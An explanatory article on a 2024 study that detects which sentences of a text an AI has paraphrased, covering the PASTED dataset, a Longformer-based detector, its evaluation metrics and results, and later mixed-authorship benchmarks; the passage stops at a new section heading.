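# Westlake University's study of finding AI-paraphrased passages in text

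## What does the study try to detect, and why sentence by sentence?

AI-text detection tries to judge from a text alone whether a language model produced it. Researchers began working on it seriously once models such as ChatGPT could write passable essays and news stories, and most of their detectors give one result for a whole text. But people often use these models to reword only a few sentences of an existing text. In *Spotting AI's Touch*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to find those sentences. Their detector reads a full text and gives each sentence a score for either whether an AI paraphrased it or how heavily. They named the task paraphrased text span detection (PTD), where a span is one or more consecutive sentences, and built a dataset, PASTED, to train detectors for it.

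Yafu Li, of Zhejiang University and Westlake University, and Zhilin Wang, of Jilin University, contributed equally to the paper. Li did the work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, and co-authors Leyang Cui, Wei Bi and Shuming Shi are from that lab. The sixth author, Yue Zhang, heads the Westlake group. Li and colleagues published the paper in August 2024 in the Findings of the ACL, a companion volume to the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference. The index ML Anthology also lists Zhang as a co-author of Fast-DetectGPT (2024) and Glimpse (2025), two detectors that need no training on labelled examples.

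### One label for a whole text

Document-level detection gives a whole text one label. The detector takes a text *x* and outputs a probability *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is either "human-written" or "machine-generated".

Zhang's group had already built a large dataset for this older task. For *Deepfake Text Detection in the Wild*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered human writing from ten existing collections, including Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, BBC news, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific abstracts. They then had 27 language models write counterparts, usually by giving a model the first 30 words of the human text and asking it to continue. The dataset contains 447,674 texts. They included so many models and kinds of writing because a detector in use has to handle text without information about which model might have written it or what kind of writing to expect. Three annotators with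 linguistics training did only slightly better than guessing when they tried to tell human from machine writing in a sample.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) renamed the dataset MAGE when they published the conference version. PASTED draws its original texts from MAGE. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detection paper from October 2026, still uses it as a benchmark and describes its human and AI writing as harder to tell apart by style than that in two rival datasets.

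A single label works tolerably when each text has a single source. But if ChatGPT has reworded two sentences in a student's fifteen-sentence essay, calling the essay "human-written" overlooks those two, and calling it "machine-generated" is wrong about the other thirteen. A probability is not much better, because 0.3 could mean that the detector is unsure about the whole text or that it has found strong signs of AI in a third of it. Li and colleagues open with a similar example, a news passage on AI regulation in which a model has rephrased some sentences. The document-level detector returns 0.7 for human and 0.3 for AI, and a reader cannot tell from those numbers which sentences were reworded. They mention plagiarism as a setting where finer predictions could support more ethical decisions.

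Someone also has to decide which single label to give a text. In its test on paraphrased texts, MAGE counts a human text that a machine has paraphrased as machine-generated. This makes sense for catching people who try to evade detectors, but is much more doubtful as a description of who wrote the text.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *SeqXGPT* that running existing detectors on single sentences works badly. Some methods, such as DetectGPT, which measures how a text's probability changes under small random edits, need more than about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to work well. The average sentence in MAGE has 19 words. Sentence-level detection therefore needs detectors built for it, and it helps if they can also use the rest of the text.

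### The task

PTD starts by splitting a text *x* into sentences *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. For each sentence *s*ᵢ the detector produces one of two outputs, depending on its design:

- a probability *p*(*c*ᵢ | *x*, *i*) for a binary label *c*ᵢ, paraphrased or not paraphrased;
- a continuous score *e*(*x*, *i*), an estimate of the paraphrasing degree *r*ᵢ, which is how far the sentence departs from the original in wording and grammar.

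Both expressions include the whole text *x*, so the detector scores one sentence at a time but can use the surrounding sentences. Much of the study's argument depends on this context.

PTD is for readers who have only the finished text, since anyone with the earlier draft could compare the two without a detector. The second kind of output is therefore an estimated distance to a sentence that the detector has never had as input. Li and colleagues want this estimate because paraphrases differ so much in extent, and a binary label treats them all alike. For example, "I lost my keys yesterday" can become "Yesterday I lost my keys", which only moves a word, or "Yesterday my keys went missing", which changes the vocabulary and the grammar.

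A PTD detector is meant to identify sentences that AI has paraphrased, whether a person or a language model wrote the original. PASTED includes original texts that language models wrote from scratch, and sentences left unchanged in those texts count as unparaphrased, so "not paraphrased" does not necessarily mean "human".

### How to score a detector

Suppose an AI has paraphrased three sentences in a text of seven. A detector scores those three 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and scores the four untouched sentences 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches two of the three paraphrased sentences, so its recall is 67%. It also wrongly flags one of the four untouched sentences, so its false positive rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive without changing recall. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector catches all three paraphrased sentences but again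 flags one untouched sentence.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrased sentence scores above a randomly chosen unparaphrased one. In the example, the paraphrased sentence scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

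The same measures apply to whole documents, and the MAGE results show why it helps to use more than one. Li and colleagues trained a detector on MAGE and tested it on kinds of writing left out of its training. Its AUROC was high, at 0.93, but it recognised only 38% of the human texts as human and labelled the rest machine-generated, because the threshold was in the wrong place even though the ranking was good. When the researchers reset the threshold using 0.1% of the data from the training set, the average of the recall on human texts and the recall on machine texts rose from 68% to 82%.

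Paraphrasing, by contrast, made the detector's ranking of texts worse, so a better threshold could not fix the problem. On new kinds of text, with GPT-4 as the machine writer, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.75 when paraphrased texts were added. Even with the adjusted threshold, it recognised 89% of the human texts but only 37% of the machine-generated ones.

For PTD, Li and colleagues report AUROC and a stricter figure, measured with the threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate. That rate applies to each sentence, and texts in MAGE average about fifteen sentences. If errors were independent, roughly one untouched text in seven would have at least one sentence falsely flagged. Errors in the same text probably cluster, which would make the true share lower, but the 1% rate still can't be read as the share of untouched texts with a false flag.

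### Why a local change is hard to see from far away

The study's case for working at the level of spans rests partly on two statistical comparisons. One concerns common words. Li and colleagues took the 100 most frequent words and asked how differently original and paraphrased texts use them. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two frequency distributions *P* and *Q*:

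*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)],

where the sum runs over the words *w*. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they part. They divided the data at random into two halves for the comparison and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The divergence between whole original texts and whole partly paraphrased texts was 0.0018. It was about thirty times as large, 0.056, between the paraphrased spans and the original spans they replaced.

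Some of that gap is arithmetic. A partly paraphrased text consists largely of untouched sentences, which dilute the change more than proportionally. For example, suppose one word makes up 10% of the original wording and 14% of the paraphrased wording. Comparing just that word with all the others, the divergence is about 0.0073. If paraphrases fill only a quarter of the document, the word's overall share is 11%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0005, a fourteenth of what it was. A count over the whole text is therefore a poor way to look for paraphrasing, because the divergence can be low even when the paraphraser left many traces.

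The higher figure is also small. The divergence can be read as the average evidence each word gives about which distribution it came from. Assuming natural logarithms and independent words, a value of 0.056 means that reaching odds of twenty to one would take about fifty occurrences of these common words, more than an ordinary sentence contains. Word frequencies support the claim that paraphrases have their own style, but a detector that judges single sentences needs more informative evidence.

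The other comparison uses perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

perplexity = exp [ −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) ].

Li and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 large, an older and fairly small model. The perplexity of the paraphrased spans centred near 12, whether a human or a machine had written the original. A perplexity of 12 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The paraphraser seems to bring both human and machine writing towards its own level of predictability.

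This helps to explain what went wrong with MAGE's detector. Machine-generated text usually has lower perplexity than human text, and the detector had come to rely on that difference. Most of the human texts it misclassified were unusually predictable. Once the test included paraphrases, the typical perplexity of human writing fell between the typical values for the various texts labelled machine-generated, so a single cut-off could not separate human writing from the rest.

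Dilution affects perplexity as well. If a text of 300 tokens has a perplexity of 20 throughout, replacing 40 of them with a paraphrase at 12 lowers the perplexity of the whole only to about 18.7, well within the range of ordinary texts. The replaced passage is still conspicuous next to its neighbours, but it would not be if the rest of the text were already near 12. A low value alone also proves little, since plain human prose can be just as predictable.

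### What was new

Wang and colleagues had already labelled individual sentences in 2023 with SeqXGPT. Their detector computes how probable each word is under four open language models, treats the resulting sequences rather like sound waves, and assigns a label to every word. The most common label within a sentence becomes the sentence's label. To make their data, they kept the first one to three sentences of a human document and had a model generate what followed, although their abstract describes the texts as "polished with LLMs". They did this with five models and 6,000 documents for each. The AI text in such data begins at one point near the top of the document and is new in content as well as wording. Generated sentences have no originals to compare them with, so the degree of change can't be measured.

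Earlier work had also measured the degree of change. Yang, Jiang and Li (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?*, collected 6,050 abstracts of computational linguistics papers and asked ChatGPT to polish each one. They then compared the original and polished texts to calculate a "polish ratio", which they measured in two ways. The first is the Jaccard distance, the fraction of distinct words across both texts that appear in only one of them. If each text has ten distinct words and they share six, then 8 of the 14 distinct words appear in only one text, and the ratio is 8/14, or 0.57. The second counts the word edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. Yang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratio from the polished text alone, and its predictions of the Jaccard distance were off by 0.07 on average.

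Their experiments also show that detectors of wholly generated text work poorly on polished text. A detector trained on complete ChatGPT answers correctly classified 99.9% of such answers and their human-written counterparts, but only 53% of the polished and unpolished abstracts, where guessing would get about 50%. A detector of the same type trained on the abstracts reached 95%.

But the polish ratio is one number for a whole abstract, so a value of 0.3 could come from light editing throughout or from a complete rewrite of three sentences. SeqXGPT can locate a passage but doesn't measure how much a sentence changed. Li and colleagues added a way to do both for paraphrases. It gives each sentence a score that can reflect how much an AI changed it from the original, in a text where the sentences before and after may be untouched.

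*Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, from about the same time, used documents that people had written with an AI system over many turns. It found detection hard, partly because the writers selected and edited the AI's sentences to suit themselves. For PASTED, the researchers chose spans at random and had a model paraphrase them, which gave them exact labels and an original for every change but made the texts less realistic.

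## How were the training data and the detector built?

To train a PTD detector, Li and colleagues needed texts in which they knew which sentences an AI had paraphrased. Ordinary documents rarely come with this information, so they created their own texts.

### From MAGE to PASTED

The original texts in PASTED are a random 10% sample of MAGE, the group's earlier dataset. A tenth of MAGE would be about 44,800 texts, but PASTED has 28,473 originals. Filtering could explain the gap, but the sample may well have come from MAGE's training set alone. By Li and colleagues' counts, a tenth of that set is about 33,200 texts, and 29% of the set is human-written, compared with 34% of MAGE as a whole. Human-written texts also make up 29% of PASTED's originals (8,272 texts).

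Machine writing is more common than human writing because MAGE can contain dozens of machine-written texts for each human one. For example, 1,000 BBC news articles led to 32,930 machine-written texts. The models range from ChatGPT down to a version of OPT with 125 million parameters, and the quality of the texts varies accordingly. One of the originals in the PTD paper is an evidently machine-written restaurant review with the line "Buddy V is already dead set against eating our food!"

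Li and colleagues say they included both human-written and machine-written text because paraphrasing a person's work can infringe copyright, and paraphrasing machine-written news can help it get past detectors.

From each original they picked a random span of 1 to 10 consecutive sentences, had a model paraphrase it, and put the result back in place. They did this in two ways:

- **Context-agnostic:** ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 Turbo version, received the span alone with the instruction to paraphrase it.
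- **Context-aware:** Dipper, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, also received the surrounding text. Dipper has settings for how much to change the vocabulary and the order of the content, and the researchers used 80 and 60, where higher values mean more change.

One original is a plot summary of *To Kill a Mockingbird* with the sentence "Despite significant evidence of Tom's innocence, the jury convicts him." ChatGPT's version refers to "substantial evidence" and says the jury "unfairly finds him guilty". Dipper's version is "Tom Robinson is convicted, despite the overwhelming evidence of his innocence." Both models strengthened the sentence slightly, ChatGPT with "unfairly" and Dipper with "overwhelming".

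Dipper sometimes changes facts too. In a review of a Thai restaurant, it replaced one soup with another and lowered the bill from about $75 to about $70. So a passage labeled "paraphrased" in PASTED has been reworded by an AI, but may not have kept its original meaning.

After filtering, the dataset has 83,089 texts:

| | Human-written original | Machine-written original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
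| Originals | 8,272 | 20,201 | 28,473 |
| Copies with a ChatGPT paraphrase | 8,272 | 20,201 | 28,473 |
| Copies with a Dipper paraphrase | 7,861 | 18,282 | 26,143 |
| Total | 24,405 | 58,684 | 83,089 |

The two kinds of copy total 54,616. Li and colleagues used about 80% of the texts for training, 10% for validation (checking the model during development) and 10% for testing. The human-written total in this table differs from the paper's, which appears to be a misprint. The paper lists 20,712 training, 2,767 validation and 2,664 test texts based on human writing, but those are the totals for Dipper's copies of both human and machine texts. The human-written rows add up to 19,389, 2,544 and 2,472.

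Most sentences in PASTED are not paraphrased. About two-thirds of the texts contain a paraphrased span, and a text has about fifteen sentences. If span lengths are spread evenly between one and ten sentences, the average span is 5.5 sentences long, and roughly a quarter of all sentences are paraphrased.

Every context-aware paraphrase comes from Dipper and every context-agnostic one from ChatGPT. If one kind is harder to detect, the reason could be the model rather than the context.

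### A harder test set

Li and colleagues also built an out-of-distribution test, with new texts, a new paraphraser and mostly new prompts. They took its 1,562 originals from MAGE's own out-of-distribution test. For that test, Li and colleagues had sampled 200 items from each of four new collections (news stories, dialogues, answers to medical research questions and film reviews) and had GPT-4 write machine versions. That comes to about 1,600 texts, so GPT-4 probably wrote around half of the 1,562 originals.

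GPT-4 then paraphrased a span in every original text under five prompts. This produced 7,810 paraphrased texts and brought the test to 9,372 texts. In two of the prompts, GPT-4 received only the span, with a request to either paraphrase it or "polish and refine" it. The other three also included the surrounding text. Two of these were again requests to paraphrase or polish, and the third was a long list of requirements, such as preserving the full meaning, fitting the context and using sophisticated language.

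GPT-4 made both the context-agnostic and the context-aware paraphrases in this test, so the two can be compared without also changing the model. Where GPT-4 also wrote the original, the paraphrased span and the sentences around it come from the same model, so there may be less contrast in style for a detector to find. Part of the test uses the same plain request to paraphrase that ChatGPT received for the training data, so that part does not test the detector on a new prompt.

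### How the detector reads a text

The detector is a modified Longformer, a language model for long documents. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list using other tokens in the text. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Longformer mostly compares each token with its neighbours, and compares only selected tokens with the whole text (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, *Longformer*, 2020). Doubling the length therefore only doubles the number of comparisons, and the model can handle documents of thousands of tokens.

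Longformer had already done well when Li and colleagues compared language models as detectors on MAGE. Its average recall was 90.5%, about the same as that of GPT-2 large, which has five times as many parameters. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models of the same general type, scored between 83% and 87%. The average text in MAGE has only about 264 words, which BERT can read in full, so Longformer's ability to read thousands of tokens matters mainly for the longest texts.

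For PTD, the detector processes a text in four steps:

1. A standard program, the NLTK tokenizer, splits the text into sentences.
2. The detector adds a marker, a special token, after each sentence.
3. Longformer reads the whole text, markers included, and produces a vector for every token.
4. An added linear layer turns each marker's vector into a score for the sentence before it, by multiplying the numbers in the vector by learned weights and adding up the results.

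Longformer uses the text on both sides of a token, so the marker after the fourth sentence can carry information about the fifth as well as the first three. The score for one sentence therefore depends on the sentences around it.

Training took two passes through the data on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. One trained version, linzw's *PASTED-aggregate*, is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its file is 592 MB, so the model is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

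### Training on labels

Li and colleagues trained five versions of the detector on the same data. One is a classifier, which learns from the binary labels *c*ᵢ, where 1 means paraphrased and 0 means original. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of paraphrasing that the detector gives for sentence *i*, the quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [ *c*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) log (1 − *p*ᵢ) ].

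For a paraphrased sentence, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a confidently wrong score of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The classifier is trained towards a score of 1 for every sentence in the paraphrased span, however much the paraphraser changed it. The light and heavy paraphrases of "I lost my keys yesterday" therefore have the same target. In the real data, ChatGPT paraphrased a review of a Las Vegas pub, changing "for a drink while you're waiting" to "for enjoying a drink while waiting" and leaving most of the rest of that sentence alone. It reworded the sentence about a friend's obsession with buffets much more heavily, but both sentences have a target of 1. The classifier may still give lower scores to light paraphrases because they are harder to recognise, but it isn't trained to score sentences by how much they changed.

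### Training on degree

The other four versions are regression models, which learn to predict a number. Their target for sentence *s*ᵢ is the paraphrasing degree *r*ᵢ = *f*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ), where *t*ᵢ is the matching passage in the original and *f* measures the difference between the two. If *e*(*x*, *i*) is the detector's estimate, training minimises the mean squared error:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *e*(*x*, *i*))².

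The regression models differ in which *f* they use. For the lexical model, *f* is 1 minus BLEU, a score that researchers originally developed to compare machine translations with human ones. BLEU counts how many of the paraphrase's word sequences also occur in the original:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words that match, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on up to four-word sequences. The factor *B* lowers the score if the paraphrase is shorter than the original, and is 1 otherwise.

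The two rewordings of the sentence about the keys get very different degrees. Ignoring capitals, all five words of "Yesterday I lost my keys" occur in the original, as do three of its four two-word sequences, two of its three three-word sequences and one of its two four-word sequences. BLEU is the fourth root of 1 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.71, so the degree is 0.29. "Yesterday my keys went missing" shares three words and one two-word sequence with the original, but nothing longer, so its BLEU is 0 and its degree is 1. Many programs replace such zeros with small values, which would lower the degree somewhat but leave it well above 0.29.

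However, BLEU is a crude measure for short sentences. "I misplaced my keys yesterday" changes only one word, but none of its four-word sequences match the original, so without the adjustment for zeros its degree is also 1.

The grammatical model applies the same formula to parts of speech. A program called Stanza replaces each word with its category, such as noun or verb, and BLEU then compares the two sequences. "I misplaced my keys yesterday" has the same sequence as the original, so its grammatical degree is 0.

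For the syntactic model, Li and colleagues use Stanza to turn each passage into a tree that shows how words group into phrases and phrases into clauses. They keep the top three levels and count the fewest nodes they would need to insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. They divide this count by the number of nodes in the larger tree. If the trees have 9 and 12 nodes and three edits turn one into the other, the degree is 3/12, or 0.25.

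The aggregate model estimates all of these measures separately. Its loss adds up the squared errors across them:

loss = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( *f*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) − *e*ⱼ(*x*, *i*) )²,

where *j* runs over the measures. The final score is the average of the estimates, so 0.8 for words, 0.5 for parts of speech and 0.3 for syntax would give 0.53. That is convenient as a single score, but the average doesn't show whether a sentence changed mainly in its vocabulary or in its grammar.

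### Matching each paraphrase to its original

All four regression models require each paraphrased sentence to be matched to the original passage *t*ᵢ it came from. Often the match isn't obvious, because paraphrasers merge, split and reorder sentences. The paraphrase had fewer sentences than the original in 41% of cases, the same number in 45% and more in 14%.

Li and colleagues matched sentences by meaning. A small language model turned every sentence into a vector, and the similarity between two vectors served as a measure of how close the sentences were in meaning. For each paraphrased sentence, the alignment algorithm takes its similarities to all the original sentences and proceeds as follows:

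1. If the highest similarity is 0.75 or less, match the paraphrase to that one original sentence.
2. Otherwise, find the longest run of consecutive original sentences whose average similarity is above 0.75, and match the paraphrase to the whole run.

Suppose a paraphrased sentence has similarities of 0.86, 0.78 and 0.20 to three original sentences. The highest is above 0.75, so the algorithm searches for a run of consecutive original sentences. All three average 0.61, which is too low, but sentences 1 and 2 average 0.82, so the algorithm treats the paraphrased sentence as a merger of those two. If another paraphrased sentence has similarities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.70, none is above 0.75, so the algorithm matches it to original sentence 3, the most similar one.

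To choose the threshold, the researchers took 1,000 paraphrases that had as many sentences as their originals, most of which matched one to one. They compared the similarity of sentence pairs in the same position with that of pairs in different positions, and 0.75 separated the two groups well.

The preference for long runs can distort the degree, though. For example, a paraphraser might copy a ten-word sentence unchanged, so that its similarity is 1.00 to the original and 0.55 to the next original sentence, also ten words long. The average is 0.775, so the algorithm matches the copy to both sentences. The copy is half as long as the two sentences together, so BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.37, and the copy gets a degree of 0.63 instead of 0. How often this happens depends on how similar neighbouring sentences are, and the paper doesn't give an error rate for the alignment.

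The algorithm also matches each paraphrased sentence separately, so two can match the same original. An original sentence that the paraphraser dropped may match nothing, and then the targets don't reflect its deletion.

### What counts as "original"

Sentences outside the paraphrased span need no alignment. Whether a person or a machine wrote them, the classifier's target is "original", and the regression models compare each sentence with itself, which gives a degree of 0. PASTED has 20,201 untouched machine-written texts and 38,483 copies in which machine writing surrounds the paraphrased span, so most of the sentences that the detector learns to treat as original are machine-written.

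GPT-3.5 Turbo (ChatGPT) is both one of the 27 models in MAGE and the context-agnostic paraphraser in PASTED, so the detector is trained on ChatGPT sentences labelled as paraphrased and others labelled as not paraphrased. Recognising ChatGPT's general style is not enough to tell them apart. The detector has to use something more specific, such as a change of style at the edge of the paraphrased span or patterns that appear when ChatGPT rewords a text but not when it writes one from scratch.

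## How well does the detector find paraphrased sentences?

In texts like those in its training data, the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on binary labels finds about 69% of the paraphrased sentences, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In the out-of-distribution test, where the texts are new and GPT-4 is the paraphraser, it finds 47%. The regression models, which estimate the paraphrasing degree, find fewer:

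| Detector | Test | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Correlation with change in wording | Correlation with change in syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | In distribution | 0.97 | 69.27% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Classifier | Out of distribution | 0.94 | 47.21% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Lexical regression | In distribution | 0.97 | 64.04% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Lexical regression | Out of distribution | 0.94 | 42.57% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
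| Aggregate regression | In distribution | 0.97 | 59.45% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Aggregate regression | Out of distribution | 0.94 | 26.21% | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The figure that Li and colleagues call "accuracy" is almost certainly recall. Their random baseline scores 0% on it, which would make little sense if the figure covered all sentences, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right about roughly three quarters of them.

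AUROC falls much less than recall at a 1% false positive rate. That recall depends heavily on the few untouched sentences with the highest scores. If the scores of paraphrased and untouched sentences followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would correspond to a recall of about 45%, which is close to the classifier's recall. The aggregate model has the same AUROC but a recall of only 26%, so it probably gives very high scores to some untouched sentences, which raises the threshold.

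Even 47% may overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Li and colleagues appear to have set the threshold separately for each test to keep the false positive rate at 1% on the new texts too. Someone using the detector on unfamiliar writing would usually have no labelled examples for setting the threshold, and a threshold set on other kinds of text can fit badly, as it did with MAGE's detector.

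### Estimating the degree of change

To test how well the detectors estimate the degree of paraphrasing, Li and colleagues correlated each detector's scores with separate measures of how much the wording and syntax had changed. The classifier's score was its confidence that a sentence was paraphrased. The regression models did slightly better than the classifier. On new texts, the aggregate model's correlations were 0.66 for wording and 0.70 for syntax, compared with 0.62 and 0.66 for the classifier. BLEU, which compares each paraphrase directly with its original, had a correlation of 0.88 with both measures. This is a rough ceiling for a detector that has only the finished text.

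The paper doesn't make clear whether untouched sentences, whose degree is zero, count towards these correlations. If they do, a detector could get a fairly high correlation just by separating paraphrased sentences from untouched ones, and might still be poor at ranking paraphrases from light to heavy.

On new text, the lexical model looks like a better choice than the aggregate model, which Li and colleagues consider the best overall. The two models have the same correlations, but the lexical model finds 43% of the paraphrased sentences, while the aggregate model finds 26%. The aggregate model probably does worse because its average includes syntax, and the model trained on syntax alone finds fewer than 10% of them.

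### Which paraphrases are hardest to find

The detector is meant to find small edits, but it does worst when an AI has paraphrased only one sentence, especially a short one. AUROC and recall improve as the number of paraphrased sentences grows, probably because a longer span provides more evidence of the paraphraser's style and more contrast with the surrounding text.

Context-aware paraphrases are also harder to find than context-agnostic ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.98. But the difference could come from the paraphrasers, Dipper and ChatGPT. For the most common words, the divergence between originals and paraphrases was 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.041 for Dipper. ChatGPT's paraphrases may therefore be easier to detect because they change the vocabulary more, whether or not ChatGPT has the context.

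In the test where GPT-4 made both kinds, AUROC stayed above 0.92 for all five prompts, including one that asked for text that detectors would miss. Access to the context therefore seems to affect AUROC only modestly, though a small difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in recall.

The detector found paraphrased sentences about equally well whether a human or a machine had written the original, with an AUROC of 0.97 for both. The type of writing mattered more. Paraphrases in technology news and scientific writing were the hardest to find, followed by those in Wikipedia articles. Paraphrases were also harder to find in texts by FLAN-T5 and by larger models, such as those from OpenAI. Li and colleagues don't explain these differences. Polished, impersonal prose may already resemble a paraphraser's output, which would make a paraphrased sentence harder to spot there than in an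 informal restaurant review.

### How much depends on the surrounding text

Li and colleagues also trained detectors on sentences without their surrounding text. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.87 and its recall from 69.27% to 33.39%. The lexical model's recall fell by a similar amount, to 31.01%. The paper describes this as a drop of "over 100%", but it is a drop of about 52%. (The classifier finds slightly more than twice as many paraphrased sentences with context as without it, which may be where the figure comes from.)

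Many paraphrases are recognisable on their own, since recall is 33% and guessing would give 1%. But the classifier needs the context to find about half of the paraphrases it detects.

The edges of the paraphrased span seem to be part of the reason. Li and colleagues measured perplexity token by token around these edges. They found that it rises at the start of ChatGPT's paraphrases, where the wording often follows on less naturally because ChatGPT had not received the preceding text. With Dipper's paraphrases, perplexity is low towards the end of the span and rises sharply in the untouched text that follows.

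In the Thai restaurant review, for example, "It was delicious" originally came right after a sentence about the food. Dipper moved the sentence about the bill to the end of the span, so "It was delicious" now follows "The bill came to about $70 for the two of us." Dipper didn't change "It was delicious," but "it" no longer has a sensible referent.

A person who moved the same sentence would have created the same problem. A jump at the edge of a span is therefore evidence of an edit, but not necessarily one by AI. PASTED has no spans that people reworded, so its results can't show whether the detector would flag those too.

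### When AI has paraphrased the whole text

It isn't clear how the detector would handle a text that AI has paraphrased from start to finish, which has no boundaries between original and paraphrased wording. Each sentence would still have context, and a consistent style over many sentences might make the paraphraser easier to recognise. But the detector might also treat that style as normal for the text and flag nothing.

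Li and colleagues didn't test sentence scores on such texts specifically, but another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence. Paraphrasing had caused MAGE's document-level detector to miss most machine-generated texts, so they put the aggregate model in front of it as a filter:

1. The aggregate model scores every sentence, and the average becomes the score for the text.
2. If that score is high enough, the text counts as machine-generated.
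3. Otherwise, MAGE's detector decides.

With the filter, recall on machine-generated texts rose from 37.05% to 78.50%, while recall on human texts stayed near 89%. The filter should work best on texts with extensive paraphrasing, because one paraphrased sentence in fifteen would hardly change the average. The large improvement suggests that the aggregate model can still give high scores when there is little unparaphrased text for comparison.

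Humans originally wrote some of the texts the filter catches, since MAGE also labels paraphrased human texts as machine-generated. The filter may also be less useful against people who use other paraphrasers to evade detection, given how much the aggregate model's recall fell with GPT-4. Oddly, recall on human texts rose from 88.78% to 88.98%, even though the filter can only add machine-generated verdicts, which can't raise it. Perhaps the two measurements used slightly different thresholds.

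### Several spans and small changes

People may ask an AI to reword several parts of a text, not just one span as in PASTED. Li and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT paraphrase two to five separate spans, each one to three sentences long, in each of 500 texts. The classifier did almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 67.68%.

The aggregate model's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but its recall rose from 59.45% to 64.76%. For this test, the researchers used a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on the validation texts, and the rate on the new texts could have been higher. The test also included no paraphrases by Dipper, which are harder to find.

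The researchers then checked whether the detectors would flag changes too small to count as paraphrasing. They hid 10% of the tokens in a text at random, had another language model, T5, fill the gaps, and kept the 1,310 results that stayed close to the original. The detectors flagged almost none of them, so a sentence without a flag can still contain a factual change made by an AI. One replacement moved six terrorism suspects from Italy to the United States.

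The detectors had more trouble with changes in sentence order. To test this, the researchers set Dipper to reorder as much as possible and change as few words as possible, which produced 273 texts. The classifier wrongly flagged the most texts, while the models trained on grammar or syntax wrongly flagged fewer. Dipper made nearly half of the paraphrased copies in PASTED, so texts it has reordered probably resemble what the detectors learned to flag. Some of the errors are debatable, because Dipper didn't only reorder. In one text that counts as unparaphrased, it corrected "Its happened" to "It's happened" and changed "providers" to "broadcasters".

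Li and colleagues list three limitations of their study. They used few paraphrasers and prompts, they built all their detectors on Longformer although a larger model such as LLaMA might do better, and they chose the spans to paraphrase at random instead of collecting edits from real users.

### Human editing and long texts: LLMTrace

Later benchmarks cover more models and more kinds of editing, and they show which cases remain difficult. But they don't include Li and colleagues' detector, and they define AI text and scores differently, so their numbers can't show whether detection has improved since 2024.

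For *LLMTrace* (2025), Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues collected English and Russian texts, about 27,700 of which mix human and AI writing. To make the mixed texts, they had models continue human texts or fill gaps in them, and had human editors change AI texts. The AI passages are therefore mostly new writing, not paraphrases of existing text. The labels mark every character, so a boundary between human and AI writing can fall mid-sentence.

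The researchers trained versions of GigaCheck, a detector that Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues introduced in *GigaCheck* (2024). The detector uses a method from image recognition, treating each AI passage as an object and predicting where it starts and ends. A prediction counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true passage. Overlap is the length the two share divided by the total length they cover. For example, if the true passage runs from character 100 to 300 and the prediction from 150 to 350, they share 150 of 250 characters, an overlap of 0.6.

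With a required overlap of 0.5, the best detector's mean average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for continued texts and 0.84 for filled gaps. For AI texts that people had edited, it was 0.73. The editors often added their own phrases inside AI paragraphs, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. A single score per sentence can't show that a sentence is partly human and partly AI, whereas *MixDetect* (2026) locates AI edits word by word. PASTED has no comparable cases, because nobody revised the paraphrases after the models wrote them.

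Long texts caused an even larger drop. GigaCheck's recall fell from 0.84 in texts of up to 200 words to 0.15 in texts of 2,000 words or more, while its precision stayed high. A long document with few flags could therefore still contain many AI passages. This may be partly because the researchers trained the detector on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a 2,000-word text. Longformer can process more than that, but the texts in PASTED are mostly short, so the results on them are weak evidence of performance on long documents.

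The detector also did much worse on unfamiliar data. On RoFT, an older dataset in which each text switches from human to AI writing at one point, it placed the switch within one sentence of the correct position 39% of the time, compared with 81% for a version of GigaCheck trained on RoFT and 40% for people.

### Edits that accumulate: OpAI-Bench

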